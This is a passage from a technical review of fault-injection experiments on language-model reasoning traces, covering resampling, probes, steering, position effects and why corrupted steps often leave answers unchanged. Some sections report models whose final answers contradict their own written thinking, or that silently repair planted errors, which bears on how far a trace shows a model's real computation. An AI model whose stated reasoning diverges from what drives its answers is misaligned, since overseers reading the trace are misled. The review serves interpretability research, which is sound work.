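The last method assumes that the probability of the original answer stays level for a while and then jumps. If it is level over 25 steps, the 50 runs from each step can be pooled to make 1,250, which is enough to detect a jump of 10 percentage points. The method can mistake a gradual climb for a jump at a single step. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady rise over five steps, it made this mistake in 81% of traces. They estimate that such climbs occur in at most 13% of the traces in their data.

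Pooling works for resampling because consecutive measurements belong to the same continuous text. It doesn't carry over directly to planted faults, because altering sentence 20 and altering sentence 21 are separate experiments, and neighbouring sentences may have different effects. An experimenter could instead screen every sentence with a few runs, then retest those that appear to have the largest effects. The retest needs fresh runs because chance partly determines which sentences look strongest after a small screen.

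#### Many runs of one trace, or many traces?

A hundred runs of one trace can show which of its steps carry weight, but they reveal little about the model in general. If an experimenter tests one step in each of Q traces with R runs per trace, the variance of the average effect is

σ²(between traces)/Q + σ²(between runs)/(QR).

More runs per trace reduce only the second term. In the extreme case, half of all traces depend completely on the step and the other half don't depend on it at all. Every run of a given trace then gives the same result, so only new traces add information, each as much as the first.

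Jia and Mu spread 21,238 altered runs over 7,691 traces, fewer than three per trace on average, and always took the model's most probable continuation. This gives precise averages for a kind of question or a position, but no usable estimate for any single step. With 14,400 runs, an experimenter could test every sentence of one trace, or three positions in each of 4,800 traces with one run per position.

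### Choosing sites more cheaply

If a method that takes little compute could predict which steps matter, the experimenter could concentrate runs on those steps. Du and colleagues tested what would be the least compute-intensive method, having a language model read the trace and pick out the important steps, and found that the models' choices matched the measured effects poorly.

An example from their data shows why. In a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, once in the problem setup and once in a point's coordinates. The two sentences were worded almost alike, but the first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to find a sign error.

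Du and colleagues scored each judge on how well it ranked the consequential steps above the others. They also computed the best score that could be expected given the noise in the measured effects. The best untrained judge, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored about a ninth of that ceiling on problems of the kind used to train the other predictors, and a sixth on a separate set. Models fine-tuned for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential in wrong traces and only 8–16% in correct ones. Some of the success on wrong traces may have been easy to achieve, since the consequential step was often the one where the model stated its answer.

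Fault injection usually starts from correct traces, where these predictions are least accurate. So an experimenter who lets a judge choose which steps to corrupt will probably miss most of the steps that determine the answer.

A model's internal activity holds more information about which steps matter. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five reasoning models on competition mathematics. They kept only questions that the model usually got wrong without a reasoning trace, cut each trace off once it was sufficient for the answer, and removed sentences that gave the answer away. They then removed as many remaining steps as they could while keeping the shortened trace reasonably probable and the model correct in at least four of five attempts.

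The order of removal matters, because a step may be removable only while another is still there. Nikankin and colleagues compared ranking the steps by gradients, with a judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and at random. The gradients measure how strongly the text of one step influences the probability of later ones. The gradient ranking left the fewest steps in nine of ten comparisons, between 18 and 31% of the shortened trace. The judge's ranking left 31 to 43% and did worse than random order in all ten, although random order had the advantage that every step was a candidate for removal.

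Next, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to predict whether a step was important or removable. The activations came from the step itself, before the model wrote anything after it. On sets with equal numbers of each kind of step, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the probe was right at least 80% of the time and the judge at most 60%.

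That comparison somewhat favours the probe. The labels came from the gradient method, so they reflected the model's internals, and Nikankin and colleagues left out the steps that were hardest to classify. The 80% accuracy was also measured on balanced sets, and when important steps are in the minority, fewer of the steps the probe flags will be important. If a quarter of 144 steps are important and the probe is right about 80% of each kind, it will flag about 29 important steps and 22 removable ones. If only three are important, it will flag about two of them and 28 others.

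Measuring the importance of sentences by resampling takes hundreds of runs per question. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* describes probes that predict these measurements. According to its abstract, the probes need many orders of magnitude less compute, which is a good reason to use them for screening. The abstract also takes their success to suggest that the measure reflects the model's computation and is not an artifact. That conclusion is weaker, because a probe can also learn to predict an artifact that is regular enough.

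None of these predictors was trained on the effects of planted faults, so a step can score low and still have a large effect when corrupted. Suppose the model writes "12 x 3 = 36" in nearly every run of the pens question. Adding that line hardly changes the probability of 30, since the model was about to write it anyway, so the line has almost no importance by Du and colleagues' measure. Removing it may not change the answer either, because the model can multiply again. But changing the 36 to 46 could produce a bill of 40. Du and colleagues make a similar point about logically necessary steps that a strong model always gets right. A low predicted score is therefore a poor reason to skip a step, and some runs should go to randomly chosen steps that the predictor ranked low.

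Forcing an answer after every sentence is another way to screen steps, and each answer takes only a few tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer's probability this way in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They found that models often moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the end of the trace, and that later steps left the probability unchanged. Stopping the models at that point shortened their traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The steps around such a jump are good candidates for tests that take more compute. Later steps still need some of these tests, because corrupting a correct step could change the answer even if the original step added nothing to it.

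### Does it matter how late the fault comes?

If faults did more harm at some positions than at others, position would be the cheapest guide of all. Three studies reach different conclusions.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report that late faults are the most harmful, a pattern they call late-stage fragility. They altered a number or inverted an operator in correct solutions to school arithmetic problems, then had Qwen2.5-7B continue from the error. In four-step traces, altering a number lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points at step two, 30 at step three and 52 at step four. They suggest that the model can still correct itself in the early steps but later becomes committed to its line of reasoning.

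*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the effect of altering a step peaks 70 to 85% of the way through the trace, then declines. The researchers altered one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how strongly the model then preferred the correct answer to the strongest alternative. They concluded that steps after the peak contribute little or nothing.

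Jia and Mu found the reverse of late-stage fragility, with later faults less often followed by wrong answers. Faults placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning were followed by a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% at halfway and 22.5% at three quarters. Silent bypass rose from 37.2% to 53.9% across the same positions.

| Study | Readout | Positions tested | Position with the largest effect |
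|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Final answer after the model resumes | Second to last step of short traces | Last step |
| *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Preference for the correct answer, with no further reasoning | Up to five per trace | From step 5 of 8 to the last step, depending on task and model |
| Jia and Mu | Final answer after the model continues | 25, 50 and 75% of the way through | 25% |

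#### What the readout explains

The readout probably explains why the peak came late in the second study. When the model is forced to answer, an early fault such as "12 x 3 = 46" has no later steps through which to spread, but a fault in the second step, such as "36 - 6 = 40", gives the model a wrong answer to copy. Once a trace has stated the correct answer, the model can still copy it despite a fault in a later sentence. The effect should therefore rise and then fall even if the model treated every step alike.

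The researchers acknowledge part of this, writing that a small effect at one step could mean that the model relies little on that step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. Their results also vary more than the 70 to 85% range suggests. The peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8 on arithmetic, but two of the three models peaked at the last of 16 steps on logic puzzles, so there were no later steps where the effect could decline. On the logic puzzles, faults made the third model, Gemma-2-9B, more confident of the correct answer on average, so its "peak" there is only the step where that reversed effect was smallest.

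Zhang and colleagues let the model keep writing after the fault and then checked its final answer. Jia and Mu did the same, so the readout can't explain the disagreement between the two groups.

#### What the last step explains

Jia and Mu never altered the last step, but the largest drops in the other study all came from altering it. The last step of an arithmetic trace usually contains the answer. If an experimenter changes "36 - 6 = 30" to "36 - 6 = 31" and the model answers 31, it has copied the line it was given, which tells us little about how much it relied on its reasoning.

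The results for inverted operators support this reading. Inverting an operator in step two lowered accuracy by 44 points when that was the last step of the trace, but by only 18 points when a third step followed. The comparison is imperfect because traces of different lengths come from different problems, but the gap is large.

The last step doesn't explain the whole increase, because the drop also doubled between steps two and three of the four-step traces. The evidence for the increase is also inconsistent. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for altered numbers at steps two, three and four, which is almost no trend, and they don't explain why these differ from the 15, 30 and 52 in the main text. Until someone repeats the experiment, the only safe conclusion from it is that a wrong final step often leads to a wrong answer.

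#### Steps left and difficulty

The decline Jia and Mu found comes from many more questions and three sets of tasks, but they warn that position isn't its only cause. A fault near the start has more steps left to spread through. The rate of wrong answers was 19.7% when one or two steps remained and 41.0% when nine or more remained.

Jia and Mu tried to separate the effect of a fault's position from that of the number of steps remaining by looking only at faults with three or four steps left. Among these, 29.4% of early faults, 23.1% of middle ones and 30.6% of late ones led to a wrong answer, so the steady decline disappeared. This comparison has its own flaw, because a trace with three steps left after its three-quarter point is much longer than one with three steps left after its first quarter, and the two come from different mixtures of tasks. Among the late faults in this group, 38.1%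 led to a wrong answer on the hardest set of tasks and 4.8% on school arithmetic. Jia and Mu conclude that task difficulty matters more than position, and that they had too few runs to separate the effects of difficulty, position and steps remaining.

The overall decline that Jia and Mu found agrees with von Recum and colleagues' result for the much longer traces of reasoning models. Together, these results make it more likely that early faults do more harm than later ones when the model can continue writing after the fault and the answer line is not corrupted. The tendency is too weak to be a basis for choosing which steps to corrupt. Nikankin and colleagues found that a step's relative position correlated only weakly with the importance their probe predicted.

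Averages may also hide what happens in single traces. Scalena and colleagues often observed the answer settling in one step. If that step comes 20% of the way through one trace and 70% of the way through another, the average over many such traces will change gradually, even though no single trace does. The step at which the answer settles also depends on the readout. In Du and colleagues' data, 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's traces with thinking mode on were likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onward, if the model could keep writing. Forcing an answer at the first step could easily have produced a wrong one in many of those traces.

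To settle the question, an experimenter would have to put the same faults into the same traces at every position and record both a forced answer and a full continuation each time. They would then compare faults within the same task that have the same number of steps remaining, and keep lines that state the answer separate from the rest.

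## Why does a corrupted step often leave the answer unchanged?

An altered run of the pens question can end in 30 for several reasons, and only some of them mean that the model did not need the altered step. Engineers use the term "masking" for anything that keeps a fault from reaching the output. Masking is very common. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes flipping bits in the graphics processors that run language models, with 4,000 runs per model. A single fault caused abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs on average, so nearly four in five runs showed no visible effect. Eight faults caused it in 85.6% of runs. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing abnormal behaviour, the expected rate for eight would be 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 85.9%, so the faults seem to have acted almost independently.

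### The outcome graph

Arlat and colleagues drew the possible courses of an experiment as a graph. They tested Delta-4, a network of four computers, by forcing chip pins in one computer's network controller to 0 or 1. Such a fault may stay dormant or become active and cause an error. Hardware checks in the controller may detect the error and disconnect the computer, after which the other three usually carry on correctly. If the checks miss the error, or the network handles it badly, the system fails.

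The graph also has a branch that a designer might not think to include, for cases where an error arose, no check responded, and the network still worked. According to Arlat and colleagues, the error may still be hidden in the system and could cause a failure later, or some mechanism they weren't observing may have removed it.

| Branch | In the pens trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is never activated | No later step reads the 46, and the answer is 30 | Silent bypass |
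| The error is tolerated without detection | The model multiplies 12 by 3 again without comment and answers 30 | Silent bypass |
| The error is detected and tolerated | The model writes that 12 times 3 is 36 and answers 30 | Self-correction |
| The error causes a failure | The model subtracts 6 from 46 and answers 40 | Error propagation |

Two of the four branches have the same label because they can look identical in the text. Arlat and colleagues could separate them because a current sensor on each injection device showed which faults became active (93% in one set of experiments). They could then exclude the dormant faults when calculating how well the system tolerated errors. A written trace has no such sensor, so if 55 of 100 altered runs end in 30, the experimenter can't tell from the answers alone in how many of those runs the 46 affected the model's later computation at all.

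An error that doesn't change the answer can also stay hidden in the trace and make a later answer wrong. Suppose the model correctly answers 30 without comment, and the customer then asks what the pens cost before the discount. If the model takes that cost from the altered line, it will wrongly answer 46.

Some faults can't change the answer even if the model follows them. If the question were whether the bill comes to more than 20 pounds, the answer would be yes whether the total was 36 or 46. Two mistakes can also cancel out, and another step may supply the correct value. In these cases, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the corrupted step.

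### What helps a model recover

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, checked each fault by hand to rule out harmless ones. They changed a number in correct solutions to school word problems, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, now several generations old. They also read every continuation themselves to see whether the model had pointed out the error, because they couldn't get a language model to do this accurately.

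All three models recovered more often when the fault added 101 to a number than when it added 1. They also recovered more often when the researchers had replaced ten characters in an earlier part of the trace with random ones, perhaps because the damaged text made further mistakes seem likely. Telling the models to look out for mistakes had a smaller effect, and no detectable effect on Llama 3's overall recovery rate.

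A further experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much evidence for the correct number remained in the text. In the pens trace, the three conditions would look like this:

- Copying error: the trace says "15 pens", but the question still says 12.
- Calculation error: the trace says "12 x 3 = 46", and 36 appears nowhere.
- Repeated calculation error: the 46 appears twice before the model continues.

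GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors and least often from repeated errors. This is good evidence that models recover partly by consulting the earlier text. The effect was larger when GPT-4 pointed out the error than when it recovered silently.

Yee and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of recovery have distinct mechanisms, since the same change affected them differently. Larger errors made GPT-4 point out more errors and silently recover from fewer, but in Llama 3 they increased both kinds of recovery, with a much larger increase in silent recovery. A single mechanism for detecting errors could produce both patterns if the size of the error also affected how often the model mentioned what it had detected.

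### Does the answer follow the trace when the task is hard?

To see whether masking depends on how hard the task is, Jia and Mu used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard or BBH, a collection of tasks in logic, language and calculation that earlier models found difficult. They had seven kinds of fault. Two were numerical, a changed number and a swapped operator, and at first they used these only on GSM8K. The other five were for MMLU and BBH:

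- asserting a wrong answer with confidence
- ruling out the correct answer
- reversing a conclusion
- adding a misleading analogy
- denying a factual premise

Besides Gemma-2-9B-IT, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy with no fault (%) | Silent bypass (%) | Self-correction (%) | Error propagation (%) |
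|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma | MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Gemma | BBH | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 55.3 | 79.7 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama | MMLU | 40.8 | 7.5 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Llama | BBH | 40.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 38.5 | 83.9 | 10.9 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek | MMLU | 52.4 | 51.3 | 46.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek | BBH | 20.2 | 41.0 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

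Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer comes to depend on its written reasoning as the task becomes harder for the model. This is plausible because a model that can easily redo a calculation doesn't need the written result, while a model at the limit of its ability has to build on the steps it has already written. However, the trend in Gemma's overall figures is weak evidence for this explanation because the kind of fault changed along with the questions.

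All five text faults led to wrong answers more often on BBH than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Within MMLU, where every question has four options, error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

#### The matched test

Jia and Mu also put text faults into GSM8K traces and numerical faults into some of the harder tasks, to separate the effect of fault type from that of task difficulty. The hard task in their main comparison is BBH's multistep arithmetic.

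| Error propagation in Gemma | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical faults | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text faults | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical faults caused about 16 times as many wrong answers on multistep arithmetic, the harder task, as on GSM8K. The size of the change hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 6.1% of the time on GSM8K and 68.1% on multistep arithmetic, and doubling it did so 5.9% and 66.4% of the time. The apparent conflict with Yee and colleagues' result on error size may arise because adding 101 to a small number in a word problem makes it look absurd, while doubling it often doesn't.

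The table also shows that numerical faults did over three times as much damage as text faults on the hard task. Jia and Mu nevertheless attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of fault. These shares depend on how they ranked the tasks. They made multistep arithmetic a separate top level of difficulty, and in this analysis that level contained only numerical faults, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of the fault. Judged by text faults, multistep arithmetic would be one of the easier BBH tasks, since its rate of 18.6% is less than half the BBH average.

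Other hard tasks showed no comparable jump. Numerical faults led to wrong answers 18.9% of the time on true-or-false expressions, 16.2% on counting objects, and between 7.4% and 18.6% on four mathematical and logical subjects in MMLU. Jia and Mu point out that a changed number is often irrelevant to a logic problem. A fault therefore seems to change the answer when it hits something that the task requires and that the model can't easily work out again. Harder tasks make it more likely that the model can't work it out again, but the fault may still hit something the task doesn't require.

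#### Lucky answers and misread answers

Jia and Mu measured difficulty by the model's own accuracy and kept only the traces that ended correctly. Together, these choices are a problem on hard multiple-choice questions, because some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses.

Suppose Gemma either reliably gives the right answer to a question or picks one of four options at random. In college mathematics, where it was right 36% of the time, it would answer about 15% of the questions reliably and get another 21% right by chance. Nearly 60% of the traces Jia and Mu kept for that subject would then have answers that were right by chance. In high-school psychology, where Gemma was right 93% of the time, the share would be under 3%. Almost any disturbance could change an answer that was right by chance, so error propagation would rise with difficulty even if Gemma relied on its traces equally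 in both subjects. The seven faults don't include a harmless rewording that could serve as a control.

A separate problem with the BBH figure is that the program that extracted the answers misread some of them, often by picking up a stray letter "A". Two people read 500 of the continuations without seeing the labels. They found that 14 of 35 BBH runs labelled "error propagation" had ended in the correct answer, but they found no such mistakes in their samples from GSM8K and MMLU. If 40% of all such BBH labels were wrong, the rate would fall from 40.9% to about 25%, close to the 22.3% for MMLU. However, 35 runs are too few to estimate the correction precisely.

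The readers also labelled 60 runs drawn at random from the whole study. They counted 6 wrong answers in 25 BBH runs, 4 in 27 MMLU runs and none in 8 GSM8K runs. The order is the same as before, but the difference between BBH and MMLU is roughly 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21. Answers in multistep arithmetic are whole numbers, which are much harder to misread, so the matched test probably doesn't have this problem.

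#### What the other two models add

Llama repeats Gemma's pattern at higher rates. Numerical faults led to a wrong answer in about 12% of its runs on GSM8K and 78% on multistep arithmetic. When a text fault on GSM8K asserted a wrong answer, Llama usually treated the problem as finished, and 97.7% of its continuations were empty. Jia and Mu counted these empty continuations as error propagation but left them out of their main figures. Such cases show that a model can adopt a wrong answer without reasoning from it. Some of Gemma's propagation may also be of this kind, since the confident assertion of a wrong answer was the text fault that most often succeeded.

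The DeepSeek model doesn't fit the gradient, because it was less accurate than Llama on GSM8K and BBH but followed far fewer faults on all three sets. Jia and Mu suggest that training on reasoning made it better at checking its work. But they put the faults into the solution that the model writes after it has finished thinking, when it has usually worked out the answer already. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about faults in the thinking itself. The model's accuracy is also a poor measure of how hard the problems were for it, because always taking the most probable continuation held it to 38.5% on GSM8K, compared with about 85% in public tests.

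### Did the model bypass the fault or correct it?

The split between silent bypass and self-correction is much less reliable than the count of wrong answers. Jia and Mu had a language model judge most of the unclear cases, then rejudged all 15,336 runs that had kept the right answer, using four versions of the instructions. The share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The count of error propagation could not change, because they didn't rejudge those runs.

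One of their examples shows why the instructions matter so much. The altered step states that "not(True)" is true, but the model then correctly treats it as false. Under the main instructions, this counts as self-correction because the model computed with the right value. The human readers called it silent bypass because nothing in the text shows that the model noticed the altered claim.

The study had labelled 119 runs as self-correction, but the readers relabelled 86 of them as silent bypass. Their labels agreed best with the version of the instructions that gave 89.2%. Under that version, about 8% of all Gemma's altered runs were self-corrections, compared with Jia and Mu's main figure of 26.9%.

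#### Looking for a sensor inside the model

If the model's internal activity showed what it did with the fault, it could serve the same purpose as Arlat and colleagues' current sensors. Jia and Mu trained probes on Gemma's activations just before, at and after the altered step. The best probe for silent bypass was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing bypass. On a smaller sample with human labels, it was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always guessing bypass.

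A probe for all three outcomes was 99.9% accurate with an earlier set of labels, based on keywords such as "wait", but only 75.0% accurate with the judge's labels. The keyword labels depended heavily on the kind of fault, so the probe had mostly learned to recognise faults. The later probes may have a milder form of the same weakness. A probe that only recognised school arithmetic would predict bypass well, because 94.5% of the runs on GSM8K were bypasses.

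Jia and Mu then tried to change the outcome by steering, or adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes. They used the direction that their probe associated with error propagation. In the main test, runs that had bypassed the fault never turned wrong (0 of 726), and about 94% of those that had followed it still ended wrong. Random directions did no better or worse. With eight directions at the strongest setting, 14 of 57 runs that had followed the fault changed their outcome. The probes can therefore partly predict how a model will respond to a fault, but they haven't isolated the cause of that response.

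### Correct answers after a wrong trace

Reasoning models finish a stretch of thinking before they write a solution for the user, which gives another place to look for masking. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored the two parts separately in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a line of thought for each question and stop right after an arithmetic mistake. Four models then continued from that opening: Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

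In one example, a woman has 16 eggs, uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. The planted line is 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter model continues from the 6 and concludes in its thinking that she makes 20 dollars. It then writes a solution with 3 + 4 = 7 and gives the correct answer, 18 dollars.

On GSM8K, the three DeepSeek models reached a wrong conclusion in their thinking but then gave the right answer in 55 to 77% of runs. They corrected the mistake within their thinking in fewer than 6% of runs. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in its thinking in 42.7% of runs and only in the final answer in 20.1%. On harder competition problems, the DeepSeek models corrected it in the final answer in 41 to 58% of runs.

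Phan and colleagues call this a hidden critique ability, meaning the model detects the error without saying so. They tested other explanations by changing the set-up. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K runs in which the model's thinking was wrong but its answer was right.

| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 14B | DeepSeek 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1 | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
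| "Wait" added after the mistake | 3.0 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Thinking ends at the mistake | 80.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| Question hidden | 12.1 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Answer must refer back to the thinking | 12.2 | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| Newly written questions | 48.7 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 |

Given the last row, the models probably had not memorized the answers. Adding "Wait" lowered the rates because the models then fixed more of the mistakes while still thinking.

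Hiding the question was meant to show that the models don't ignore the thinking and solve the problem again. It doesn't fully show this, because the trace in the published example still contains the 3, the 4, the 16 and the price. A model can redo the sum from those numbers without detecting the error, and the line "3 + 4 = 7" in the solution shows the model redoing it. A better test would hide the question and also shorten the planted line to "she uses 6 eggs". If the correct answer still appeared as often, the models could not have got it by repeating the sum.

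#### The evidence from activations

Phan and colleagues also trained probes to identify which runs had recovered from a planted mistake. Among runs with the same kind of mistake, the probes scored between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the probes used activations from the text of the final answer. By then the recovered runs contained a solution that contradicted the thinking, while the unrecovered runs usually repeated the thinking. The probes may have picked up that contradiction rather than any earlier detection of the mistake.

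The steering results are stronger. The steering direction was the average difference in activations between recovered runs and ordinary correct ones. Adding it while Qwen3-4B wrote raised the model's accuracy after a planted mistake from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The direction therefore influences whether a model accepts the preceding text. It also corresponded to words such as "Wait", "however" and "wrongly". It may be a general tendency to disagree, since adding it sometimes made Qwen3-4B report errors in correct solutions.

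Jia and Mu's failure to steer Gemma doesn't contradict this. They used a different kind of model, derived their steering direction differently, and mostly tested whether it would reverse an outcome they had already recorded.

#### Why the thinking so rarely corrected itself

Von Recum and colleagues also studied models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and they often saw the models openly correct the faults. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more frequent right after most kinds of fault and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the same family of models hardly ever corrected the planted mistake while thinking.

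The style of the planted text may explain much of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues inserted faults into a trace the model had written itself, with its usual hesitations. Phan and colleagues began the thinking with a few short, confident sentences from GPT-5, which was instructed not to hint at any mistake. In von Recum and colleagues' study, paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt and, when it came early, shortened most models' traces by about 60%. A brief, confident opening may lead a model to continue in the same style and check less.

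However, doubt may matter less than this suggests. Von Recum and colleagues tried adding "Wait" after every fault on logic problems. For faults early in a trace, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the fault began an unrelated line of thought, but by only 0.9 points when it was a false reasoning step. The models already recovered from most false steps, so there was little to gain.

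Recovery depends more on which model continues the reasoning than on which model wrote it. When QwQ-32B, the strongest of three models in one test, continued altered traces from the weakest, it recovered on 97% of the problems. The weakest model recovered on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's altered traces. Two strong models also stayed above 99% accuracy after five false steps with reasoning between them.

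#### Natural mistakes

Models seem much worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues scored unaltered runs in the same way, and on GSM8K at most 1.9% of them had wrong thinking but a right answer. Most unaltered runs had nothing to recover from, so the fairer figure is the share of wrong conclusions that the model later repaired. Calculated from their numbers, this share is 5–11%, depending on the model. After a planted mistake, the 32-billion-parameter model repaired at least 74%.

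They infer that models don't use their critique ability on their own errors. A simpler explanation is that planted errors are easier to fix than the model's own. A model that can add 3 and 4 will correct a planted error in that sum when it redoes the addition, but it is likely to repeat a mistake it made by itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports a search of unaltered traces for errors that models had made and then silently fixed. The search found no evidence of them, except in cases where the model had probably seen the question in training. A high recovery rate after planted errors therefore shouldn't be taken as the rate at which a model repairs its own reasoning.

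### What an unchanged answer supports

If changing 36 to 46 doesn't affect how often the model answers 30, the experimenter can conclude that, with this fault and this question, the model didn't need the line to contain 36 in order to reach 30. The line can fairly be called decorative in that limited sense, but the model may still have taken it into account, and may have used the 36 in the reference run.

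Further readouts can narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | Extra readout | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The fault was harmless | Work out the answer that the altered text implies | It is the same as the original answer |
| The model never took in the 46 | Compare doubt and length with those after a harmless rewording | No difference |
| The model did the sum again | Hide the 12 and the 3 in both the question and the trace | The answer 30 becomes rarer |
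| The model corrected the line in writing | Have people read the continuation | It mentions the mistake or the right total |
| The error is still hidden in the text | Ask for the total before the discount | The model answers 46 |

A test that hides the numbers also needs a control that hides them but keeps the original line. If the model can't reach 30 from "36" without seeing the 12 and the 3, then its failure to reach 30 from "46" isn't evidence that it had been using those numbers to correct the error.

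The comparison of lengths also needs a control. In von Recum and colleagues' data, a false step lengthened the traces of one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by about 10%, while a correct step written by another model lengthened them by 1%. That difference suggests that the model reacted to the false content. The traces of Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew by about 390% after a false step but by 404% after a correct one, so the growth can't be attributed to the false content. A lack of difference is weaker evidence than a difference, because a model could take in the false content and recover without writing more than usual.

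An experimenter who has only the final answers should report how many of them changed and leave the unchanged runs as a single group. To divide that group into bypasses and corrections, the experimenter needs at least a written definition of what counts as noticing the fault, and people to apply it to a sample of the runs.

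## What if one step can stand in for another?

A fault in one step may have no effect because another step supplies the same result. Suppose the model ends its trace for the pens question with a check, "3 x 12 - 6 = 30". Treat the two original lines, "12 x 3 = 36" and "36 - 6 = 30", as a single step, the calculation. Suppose also that the model can answer 30 from either the calculation or the check, but not without at least one of them. (A real model could often go back to the question instead.)

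| Calculation | Check | Does the model answer 30? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Yes |
| Corrupted | Intact | Yes |
| Intact | Corrupted | Yes |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | No |

An experimenter who alters only one step at a time never tests the case in the last row, and will conclude that neither step affects the answer, even though the model can't reach it without at least one of them.

A step is necessary if corrupting it alone changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model can still reach the answer from it when the other steps are wrong. The calculation and the check are each sufficient, but neither is necessary. But if the model needs both a line that gives the cost of the pens and another that gives the discount, each line is necessary and neither is sufficient.

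Altering one step at a time tests only for necessity. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that also tests for sufficiency. In a post about that work, Zhao and colleagues warn that testing only for necessity can mislabel a step that checks earlier work, or an alternative solution, as unfaithful.

### How much do real traces repeat themselves?

Nikankin and colleagues removed groups of steps because intervening on a single step often had no measurable effect. Their procedure tries removals one after another. In the pens trace, it would remove whichever of the two steps it tried first and then label the other as important, although the two are interchangeable.

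Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how many of a trace's final steps a model can do without. They took 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models, cut each one after its first step, its second and so on, and forced an answer at each cut. On average, 61 to 93% of the steps came after the first correct forced answer, depending on the model and the set of questions. In six of the eight combinations of model and question set, the median number of steps needed for a correct answer was one.

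These figures probably overstate how much the steps repeat one another. The shortest opening that Zhai and colleagues counted was one step, so a question the model could answer with no trace is counted as needing one step. When they gave the same openings to GPT-4o-mini, the redundant share fell to between 31 and 60%. Some of the redundancy therefore comes from what the original model can work out by itself rather than from repetition in the text.

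The redundant share also depends on how hard the questions are and on what counts as a step. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports 58% for easy questions and 34% for hard ones, and 51% when each step is a sentence and 33% when each is a paragraph.

An experimenter can't solve this problem by first deleting the reflective steps, where the model checks its work. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes training smaller models on shortened traces. Removing more or fewer reflective steps did not significantly change the models' accuracy, as long as the total number of steps stayed the same. The researchers concluded that useful information is spread over both reflective and other steps.

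*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that removing single steps can't distinguish decorative steps from redundant ones, and tries to rule out redundancy with a calculation. When GPT-5.4 classified texts as positive or negative, removing a step changed the answer only 0.1% of the time. The researchers take this to imply at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which is implausible. For another model, MiniMax, the rate was 37%, which they take to imply about three.

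Both estimates are roughly 1 divided by the rate. That formula would be right if the model picked one route at random and stuck to it, because removing a step would then spoil only the runs that used it. But if the model can switch routes, as in the pens example, two routes are enough to reduce the rate to 0. The calculation therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.4 ignored its written steps, though it may well have done so on such an easy task.

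### Dividing the credit

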